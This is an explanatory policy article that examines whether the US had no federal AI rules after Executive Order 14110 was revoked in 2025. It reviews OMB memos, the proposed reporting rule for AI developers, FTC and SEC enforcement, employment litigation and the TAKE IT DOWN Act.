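# Did the United States Have No Federal AI Rules in 2025? The "AI Wild West" Claim

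## The claim and the order that was revoked

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the federal government's main policy document on artificial intelligence, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Ten days later, the Washington Examiner article *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025) reported that the industry was again "a Wild West of possibilities and pitfalls". It also stated outright that, with the order gone, "there is no longer a regulatory framework for AI." But near the end, the article cited Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond disliked Biden's order and expected Trump's replacement to be better, but he still stressed that some government oversight remained, including the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce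 Department that tests advanced models.

Others made versions of the claim in the same weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 21 January that Trump had undone "government-imposed constraints" on AI, and quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who called this "a great move". The next day the Malaysian newspaper The Star, in *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025), reported that the United States now lacked "formal AI development guidelines". *Trump goes all gas, no brakes on AI*, in the trade publication Fierce Network, described the revocation as "effectively removing federal oversight of the technology". Its main interviewee, the analyst Jack Gold, thought it dangerous to let companies regulate themselves. In Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy*, Nicole Gill of the nonprofit Accountable Tech listed protections against AI fraud,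 housing discrimination and unsafe medical tools, and concluded, "With this order gone, these protections disappear."

Supporters and critics of the revocation largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether it was good. Gerry Stegmaier, a lawyer at Reed Smith, dissented, telling Roll Call that companies would still face legal consequences for decisions they made with AI tools.

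### What the claim can mean

Read literally, "no regulatory framework" means that no federal law applied to AI. A single case of a regulator or court applying an existing law to a company's AI product is enough to refute that, so the relevant evidence is enforcement. The administration itself acted as though federal rules already affected AI. In September 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public to identify existing federal statutes, regulations and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder" AI.

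A narrower reading of the claim is that Congress and federal agencies had written no rules specifically for AI. Refuting it requires legal texts that name AI and impose duties on someone. Lawsuits under older consumer or civil rights laws are not enough, because those laws apply whatever technology a company uses.

The narrowest reading of the claim is that no binding federal rule governed the companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testing it means searching federal law for duties that fall on those developers. A regulation for hospital software or a policy for a federal agency's own chatbot does not disprove it.

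The kind of legal instrument involved determines which of these the revocation could have made true. Congress passes statutes, and a president cannot repeal them by order. Agencies issue regulations under statutes, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments, and a final regulation binds the people it covers. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind a private company only through powers that the Constitution or a statute gives the president, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Guidance is an agency's published reading of the law it enforces, and withdrawing it does not change the law.

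The revocation of EO 14110 left the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 in place. CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces the Act with a note underneath recording that the order is revoked. Regulations can be almost as durable as statutes. In 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing its AI Diffusion Rule, a separate export control on advanced chips and some model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The law firm Pillsbury nevertheless advised exporters that the rule "remains codified and legally in effect".

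### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order mostly gave instructions to the government. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, counted more than 100 requirements for federal agencies. A line-by-line count in *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found 150, all of them for federal entities. The largest single topic, with 21 requirements, was hiring and keeping people with AI skills in the civil service. The order also had consequences for business, which the law firm Akin pointed out to clients in *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, while noting that Biden had directed the order primarily at agencies.

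Stanford HAI found that 72 percent of the order's requirements had a fixed deadline and that 94 percent of those deadlines fell within a year. On 30 October 2024, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* that agencies had completed every action due by then, "more than one hundred in all".

That was the administration's own assessment, and the outside checks are a little less conclusive. GAO found that all 13 requirements it examined had been fully implemented, but it had picked ones with clear deliverables, on management and hiring. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements that the White House claimed to have met by the 180-day mark. It relied on public information, so agencies may have met the other 20 without leaving a public record. Either way,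 much of the order consisted of tasks that agencies had already completed. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) two days after the revocation: "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded."

Much of the finished work was reports and guidance, such as the Labor Department's best practices for employers, but some of it was binding. The White House list includes two such regulations. One, from the Department of Health and Human Services, set transparency requirements for AI and other predictive algorithms in certified health information technology. The other, a civil rights regulation under the Affordable Care Act, requires health care providers to take steps against discrimination when they use AI to support decisions about care. Regulations like these get their legal force from statutes, so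 cancelling Biden's order did not repeal them. The health technology rule alone counts against the claim that no federal rule specific to AI survived 20 January.

### The reporting demand on companies

Journalists writing about the order were usually referring to section 4.2, in which Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models." These are large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies would also have to report any very large computing clusters they had.

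The instruction went to the Secretary, so companies had no obligations under it until the department acted. The department needed a statute to act under, and it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information from industry to assess its ability to support the national defense.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security took the first step on 26 January 2024 by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that these companies "now must share this information". Only the one survey existed, although that wording suggested a standing duty. By October the White House could report that the companies had told the department about their plans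 to train powerful models, their computing clusters and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

The second step was meant to turn the survey into a routine. On 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2024). It would have covered any person or organization in the United States, and any American company's foreign branches, that was doing either of two things or planned to within six months:

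- training an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations, a measure of the total arithmetic that goes into training;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal networking.

Under the procedure, a covered company would email the bureau its plans for the next six months by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions had to cover the company's training activities, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests. The bureau could add others. A company that no longer did anything reportable would confirm this for seven quarters in a row and then stop reporting.

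The proposal would have affected few companies. When the bureau published it, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and acknowledged that the computing threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents.

Even so, Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought the proposal mattered a good deal. Leading developers already shared some safety information voluntarily, but under the regulation the bureau, instead of the developers, would decide what they shared and when. Companies that refused would risk civil and criminal penalties. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, also addressed the main legal objection. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, had argued in its comment that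 the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute, which the government should not use in peacetime for purposes unconnected to defense manufacturing. Bullock replied that the act defines "national defense" very broadly and that presidents of both parties had for decades used it for purposes not directly related to defense production. The government had mostly used the information-gathering power for one-off studies, but the statute did not limit it to them.

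The companies did not object to reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted limits on what the bureau could ask and how it could use the answers. Bullock expected an amended version to take effect soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

There is no sign that the bureau ever finalized the proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a policy database, listed it as not finalized in mid-November 2024. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* still described the rulemaking as "proposed" when it reported that the work had halted on 20 January. An automated tracker of federal documents shows no final rule paired with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment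 of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, though this is weak evidence. No formal notice of withdrawal has come to light either. The bureau most likely left the rule as a proposal, which has no binding force.

Several press accounts therefore need correcting. The Washington Examiner wrote that Biden's order "required AI companies to share key safety information and test results" before they released new models, and Roll Call described it similarly. Some companies had answered a compulsory survey, but no regulation required continuing reports. The proposed regulation would have imposed duties tied to training runs and computing clusters, and would not have given the government power to hold back a release. Bloomberg Government, in *Trump Pushes to Make US an AI Superpower, With Fewer Guardrails* (2025), was more accurate in reporting that Trump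 had halted the "implementation" of requirements for developers.

The government had some access to models before their release. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation complained to the Washington Examiner that agencies used this access to press developers into "fixes". But the pre-release testing that the White House described in October 2024 took place under agreements that two developers had signed with the AI Safety Institute.

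### What the revocation did

Trump revoked EO 14110 through EO 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it among 78 entries that also cover climate, immigration and diversity policy. In a December 2025 order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he instead credited the revocation to EO 14179, which was issued three days after EO 14148.

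The cancellation ended the instructions that agencies had not yet carried out, including the one to collect reports from AI developers, but it did not by itself undo what agencies had already done. In EO 14148, Trump told two White House officials to review all actions taken under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". The order also said that nothing in it impaired the authority that the law gives to agencies. That authority included powers under the Defense Production Act, which the bureau had received through an older order, EO 13603, that is not on Trump's list. On 21 January 2025, the Commerce Department could still have sent AI companies another survey, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to do so.

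EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a second, more specific review. Trump directed three senior advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "consistent with applicable law". In the meantime, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. Trump also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days. The review presupposes that the earlier actions remained in force until somebody changed them. The Washington Examiner nevertheless described EO 14179 as having "further rolled back regulations".

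Other Biden policies on AI were outside both reviews for a time. An order of 14 January 2025 on building AI data centers stayed in force until Trump revoked it that July, according to the notes in CounselStack.

It is hard to establish how much the review of actions under EO 14110 changed. Early reports could mislead, as they did about the AI Safety Institute. In January 2025, Biometric Update's *Trump puts brakes on Biden-era AI regulation* referred to the institute's "dissolution", but at the end of that month Hammond described it as still in place. Neither of Trump's January orders names the institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, in a statement indexed by Longterm Wiki. Nothing in the January orders shows that the review led to the renaming.

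The clearest result was a change in the rules for the government's own use of AI. In EO 14179, Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise the two memos, M-24-10 and M-24-18, that told agencies how to use and buy AI. The office replaced both in April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22, which also bind agencies.

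## Legal texts: the rules for the government's own use of AI

The April 2025 memos were based on two executive orders from Trump's first term and two acts of Congress. All four predate EO 14110 and remained in force after its revocation.

### The older orders and statutes

EO 13859, from February 2019, mainly concerns research and coordination. In it, Trump told agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more government data to researchers and help train workers. He also asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise agencies on regulating AI outside government, which it did in November 2020 in memo M-21-06. That advice was still current in 2025, when a footnote in OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directed agencies to it.

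The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (EO 13960, December 2020) sets out nine principles for agencies' use of AI outside national security and defense, including lawfulness, accuracy, safety and regular monitoring. Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses, and bring any use that conflicts with the order into line or retire it.

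Agencies were still acting on EO 13960 after Biden's order was revoked. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* cites it as one of three sources of the duty to report AI uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) also cites it. In a 2025 review, GAO listed both first-term orders among the sources of agencies' AI requirements.

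The two statutes appear in the notes to the U.S. Code section titled *Responsibility of Director*. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, OMB must send every agency a memo on buying and using AI and update it every two years for a decade. The memo must cover how to remove barriers to AI, protect civil liberties and reduce discriminatory bias. Within 180 days of each version, every agency must publish either a plan for following the memo or a statement that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to.

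The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 wrote the inventories into law for five years, exempting the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also requires OMB to make sure AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data. Congress told OMB to consider the principles in EO 13960 when writing its memo, so they would keep some legal weight even if a president revoked that order.

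A president can therefore have OMB rewrite its AI memo, but only Congress can remove OMB's duty to issue one. That duty doesn't guarantee that OMB will act on time. The first memo was due in September 2021, and OMB issued it in March 2024.

### What applied between 20 January and 3 April 2025

That first memo, M-24-10, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. One commenter on the draft doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop. OMB replied in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that the two statutes and its long-standing power over federal information technology supported the requirement. Revoking EO 14110 did not remove any of that authority.

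M-24-10 and M-24-18, the companion memo on purchasing, therefore stayed in effect after 20 January. The memos that replaced them on 3 April expressly rescind them, which would have been unnecessary if they had already lapsed.

EO 14179 gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to complete the revision, and OMB finished ten days late. Until OMB finished, agencies had to follow the Biden-era safeguards, including the duty to stop non-compliant uses. They may not have followed them closely, because Trump had asked for interim exemptions from the policies his advisers objected to, and an agency expecting a looser memo within weeks had little reason to switch a system off.

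### What OMB kept and what it loosened

M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced M-24-10. The White House announced it alongside a second memo and promised to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", but much of the old structure remained. Every agency still needs a chief AI officer, major agencies still need an AI governance board, and the inventories continue. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) concluded that OMB had chosen "not to dismantle that architecture but instead to reinforce it."

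The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, a single category that replaced the separate Biden-era ones for rights and safety. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
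- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, such as controlling traffic, forecasting crime and screening applicants for federal jobs. A use stays in the category even if a person supervises the decision.

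The memo set these deadlines, counted from 3 April 2025:

| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Name a chief AI officer |
| 2 July 2025 | Convene an AI governance board (major agencies) |
| 30 September 2025 | Publish a compliance plan and, for major agencies, an AI strategy |
| 29 December 2025 | Update internal policies and write one for generative AI |
| 3 April 2026 | Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI |

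The last date was a considerable concession, because agencies should have had the earlier safeguards in place by December 2024 and OMB now gave them another 16 months. For the rest of 2025 they had to prepare, but the deadline for documenting the new safeguards had not yet arrived.

OMB also loosened some of the safeguards. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists compared the two memos in *Who Governs Government AI* (2026) and found that the new one had dropped several duties. Agencies no longer had to give public notice in plain language, notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, or let people opt out. The new memo also replaced specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination with a more general duty to document possible effects on civil rights. Brookings noted that the list of presumed high-impact uses no longer covered election infrastructure or imitating a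 person's likeness without consent.

Accounts of the waiver rules are less reliable. A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Langevin calls this test more permissive than the Biden-era one, but the Biden-era memo, M-24-10, used the same wording. Brookings describes public disclosure of waivers as new, but OMB had announced in 2024 that agencies would have to publish a summary of each one.

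### An example: a model for disability claims

Suppose the Social Security Administration wants a model that reads applicants' medical records and recommends whether to grant disability benefits. The agency first has to decide whether the use is high-impact. OMB's list includes ruling on requests for federal benefits, so this use is presumed to be high-impact. An official might argue that the model is not a principal basis for any decision, perhaps because it only puts documents in order. The official would have to explain this in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency would have to publish a summary.

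If the use is high-impact, seven minimum practices apply. First, the agency has to test the model before launch in a way that reflects real conditions. It might run the model on several thousand old claims and compare its recommendations with the final outcomes. If the vendor will not share its code or data, the agency has to test without them, for example by sending the model queries and studying the answers.

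The second practice is a written impact assessment. This covers:

- the model's purpose and expected benefit, with evidence;
- the quality of the data and its suitability for the task, including what it contains about legally protected groups;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- costs, and a schedule for repeating the assessment.

Someone in the agency who did not work on the model then reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

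Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harmful changes, such as a rise in wrongful denials for applicants with mental illness after a software update. The agency must also train its claims examiners to interpret the system's recommendations and act on them.

The fifth practice is human oversight suited to the stakes, with a fail-safe where practicable. For instance, the system might send every incomplete file to an examiner. The sixth requires that rejected applicants have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Social Security already has an appeals process, which it could extend to these decisions. Finally, the agency must give users and the public a way to comment on the system, where appropriate.

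If the model does not meet these requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" using it, unless the chief AI officer has granted a waiver. The officer must report any waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still justified. The agency could also start with a pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if it is small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. The agency must still apply the practices to the pilot where practicable and, when possible, let applicants choose whether to take part.

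M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell an applicant that a model contributed to a rejection, though due process or another law might. Enforcement is also fairly weak. OMB relies on agencies' reports and periodic reviews, and in 2024 it declined to commit to penalties such as withholding approval of an agency's budget.

### Buying AI

If Social Security bought the model from a company, OMB's purchasing rules, M-25-22, would also apply. The agency would bring together staff from different fields to identify the risks and judge early whether the use was likely to be high-impact. It would normally disclose that judgment in its request for bids and tell vendors what documentation it needed. Before choosing a product, it would test the competing ones as far as practicable.

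The contract would then bar the vendor from using the agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without explicit consent. It would also require the vendor to give the agency enough access and time to evaluate the AI independently, using test data the vendor could not see. Other terms would make it easier to change suppliers later, for example by letting the agency move its data and models elsewhere. The memo also makes it policy to favor American-made AI. It does not cover ordinary commercial software with minor AI features, such as a word processor that suggests text.

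These rules had a gap. OMB rescinded M-24-18 on 3 April 2025, but M-25-22 covers only contracts from requests for bids issued on or after 30 September, 180 days later, and renewals or extensions after that point. As written, neither memo's contract rules covered a new purchase that began between those dates. General laws on procurement, privacy and cybersecurity still applied, as did the advice on buying AI in M-25-21.

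In July 2025 Trump added a rule about what the government's AI systems produce. EO 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must include these requirements and make the vendor pay to remove the model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor violated them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing information such as the standing instructions they give a model.

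OMB had 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order. It issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, about three weeks late. The White House still listed it among OMB's memos in mid-2026, along with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed EO 14110. Congress had asked for a voluntary framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so revoking the order did not affect the framework's legal basis.

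NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. To "govern" means setting policies and making particular people responsible for risk. To "map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. An organization then "measures" those risks through testing and tracking, and "manages" them by deciding which to deal with first and acting on them.

A company can ignore the framework without breaking any law, unless a contract or another rule requires the company to follow it. It is therefore wrong to call the framework "in force", and its continued existence is weak evidence against the "Wild West" claim.

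In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The administration did not propose withdrawing the framework. It is unclear whether NIST has made the changes.

### Did agencies comply?

Agencies did much of the required paperwork, some of it late. Langevin reports that most published their strategies and compliance plans in September and October 2025, around the 30 September deadline. The inventories took longer. According to the trade publication FedScoop, internal guidance from June set a 4 November deadline for sending them to OMB, but that date fell during a government shutdown. OMB later moved the deadline to 22 December and gave agencies until 28 January 2026 to publish. The EPA first posted its inventory on 10 February.

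OMB released the combined inventory on 14 April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that it contained 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half (1,818) were deployed or in pilots.

The apparent doubling is uncertain. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a 2024 total of roughly 2,133, which would make the increase about 69 percent. NASA alone reported 425 uses, up roughly 2,260 percent. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the overall rise probably reflected both better reporting and more AI, as well as NASA's increase.

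The inventories are better evidence that the reporting rules worked than that the safeguards did. Agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and FedScoop found that the number they declared varied substantially. Agencies also answer OMB's questions about their own testing, monitoring and appeals for each deployed high-impact use.

There is also little information on waivers. Of the four agencies whose compliance plans Langevin examined, two expected to grant none: the Labor Department and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C. The court services agency was still writing its procedure for handling waivers. The other two, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, had not disclosed whether they had any.

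Compliance was already patchy before Trump's second term. In December 2023, GAO found that only 10 of 23 major civilian agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. Of the 20 that reported AI uses, 15 had inventories with incomplete or inaccurate data.

### Whom the rules cover

The orders, statutes and memos impose duties specific to AI, so they refute the claim that no such federal rules existed in 2025. But those duties fall on federal agencies. OMB's memo M-25-21 expressly does not cover the regulation of AI outside the government. The memos affect contractors only indirectly. Brookings points out that the government normally has to write such requirements into procurement regulations or contracts before they bind a contractor.

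That could still influence the wider market, because vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers, according to Brookings. But a company can avoid these terms by not selling to the government. A frontier developer with no federal customers could train and release a model in 2025 without any obligations under M-25-21, M-25-22 or EO 14319.

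## The enforcement record: existing law applied to companies

Most of the federal law that affects AI companies does not mention AI. Congress usually forbids a result, such as deceiving customers, refusing credit because of race or selling an unsafe medical device, and the ban applies whatever tool produces that result. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so it covers a company's lies about its chatbot just as it covers lies about other products. Regulators and courts applied such statutes to AI several times in 2025, which refutes the broadest version of the "Wild West" claim. Those cases do not establish how vigorous enforcement was, and in some fields the government reduced enforcement.

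### A loan application scored by a model

Suppose a lender's model gives a car loan application a score of 580, and the lender rejects it because the cutoff is 620. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, the binding regulation under it, both apply.

The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must give its reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific, so saying that the score was too low is not enough. The lender has to identify what lowered the score. It can look this up on a simple scorecard, but with a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of variables, it needs a method for estimating how much each one contributed. "High balances relative to credit limits" is an acceptable reason if those balances actually lowered the applicant's score. A lender that cannot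 identify the real reasons cannot comply, even if its model is accurate.

The Act also forbids discrimination on grounds including race, sex, religion and age. A model that deducts points because an applicant is a woman plainly violates it. A variable that seems neutral, such as the type of phone an applicant uses, is a harder case if it lowers one group's scores far more than another's. Under a doctrine called disparate impact, regulators have long treated using such a variable as a possible violation even when the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the variable serves a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet in a less harmful way.

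None of this came from EO 14110, which only encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to consider using its existing powers against biased lending models. Later changes at the bureau mattered more than the order's revocation. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the bureau had explained that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit even when they use a complex model. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. Lenders may now be less sure how the bureau will interpret the law, but they must still give reasons.

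The protection against disparate impact weakened considerably. In EO 14281, issued on 23 April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and told the CFPB and the Justice Department to review their pending credit discrimination cases that relied on it. The order changed enforcement, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed to change the law itself by amending Regulation B to state that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons, and the existing text still applied throughout 2025. A rejected applicant could also still sue the lender without the government's help.

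### False claims about AI

The clearest AI cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were about ordinary false advertising. One was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer and employed no attorneys to check its work. The FTC's order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. The commissioners approved it unanimously on 16 January 2025, four days before the revocation, and announced it in February. The case shows that the law covered AI, but it gives little indication of what the new administration would do.

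Workado is better evidence on that point, because the FTC brought the case in April 2025. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as 98 percent accurate. *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, from Law360 (2025), reports that independent testing put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53 percent, and that the FTC based its case on Section 5. The agency alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers that it had used a wide range of material. In August, the FTC approved a final order that requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim when it makes the claim, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports for four years.

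The same month, the FTC sued Air AI, which marketed "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace customer service staff and make its buyers a lot of money. The FTC alleged that some customers lost as much as $250,000 and that the company rarely honored its refund guarantee. The FTC cited two existing regulations in its complaint, the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Business Opportunity Rule, neither of which is about AI. Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case* (2025) counted it as the agency's third case under Trump over exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement that would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities. The proposed judgment was $18 million, but the operators could not pay it and would hand over only $50,000.

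Securities law similarly prohibits misleading investors about AI. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing most of them by hand. In January, shortly before the revocation, the commission had also settled with the restaurant technology company Presto Automation over misleading statements about its AI for taking drive-through orders.

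Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand information from companies for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. In September 2025 the agency used this power to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies also had to describe how they develop characters, make money from users' engagement, enforce age limits and handle personal information from conversations. The orders are not evidence that any company broke the law, but a federal agency could still compel some of the largest AI developers to answer questions about safety after EO 14110 was revoked.

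### Medical devices and hiring software

Medical devices are the main exception to the pattern of regulators acting after harm occurs. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that diagnoses or treats disease can count as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before companies may sell them. To sell a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, for instance, a company would typically have to show that the program is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. By 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI. It does not review all health software, because Congress excluded many general wellness apps and some programs that help doctors make decisions.

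In the most important employment case, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its screening tools. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim, brought under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, to go forward as a nationwide collective action that other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

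The suit continued while the government's own work on such cases shrank. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) took its AI guidance off its website, including documents on how disability law and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 apply to hiring software. In September it told staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month, in line with Trump's April order. This was a serious change in enforcement for AI, because a worker rejected by a screening tool can rarely show that anyone intended to discriminate. But the law still covered disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Workers could still hire a lawyer and sue, though they had lost a public agency that might have investigated for them.

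### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress also passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, four months after revoking Biden's order. It deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent and explicitly covers images made with "machine learning, artificial intelligence" or other software. It therefore counts against both the claim that no law applied to AI and the narrower claim that no federal rules mentioned it.

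The Act calls a fake image a "digital forgery" if it shows an identifiable person and a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic one. Publishing a forgery of an adult online is a crime when all of the following are true:

- the person publishes it knowingly and without the subject's consent;
- the subject did not voluntarily expose what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- it does not depict a matter of public concern;
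- the publisher intends to cause harm, or the publication does cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors it is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant intended to humiliate, harass or otherwise abuse the child or to gratify someone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months, or 30 months if the subject is a minor. Consent to the making of an image does not count as consent to its publication. The law exempts good-faith reports to the police and legitimate medical, scientific and educational uses, among others.

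The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but Congress gave platforms a year to set up a process for removal requests. Since 19 May 2026, this requirement has applied to websites and apps that mainly host users' content, but not to email or broadband providers. The person in the image sends a signed request that identifies the image, briefly states that it was published without consent and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Platforms are not liable for taking down a lawful image in good faith, so they have a reason to remove doubtful material without checking it closely. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, noted that free-speech advocates fear the short deadline will lead to misuse and censorship.

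The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) identifies several questions that courts may have to settle. The Act does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending an image to one person counts. The removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal provisions also mention digital forgeries. A court could therefore conclude that platforms do not have to remove AI fakes, although the Act's definitions suggest otherwise because they describe a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The Act also does not explain how the removal duty fits with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from much of the liability for what their users post.

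Prosecutors have already used the Act's criminal provisions. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. According to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on a phone, and used AI to make sexual videos of a woman that went to her co-workers. Prosecutors believe this was the first conviction under the Act. In September a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years for all the crimes. The Act's maximum is two or three years per offense, so older statutes probably account for most of his sentence.

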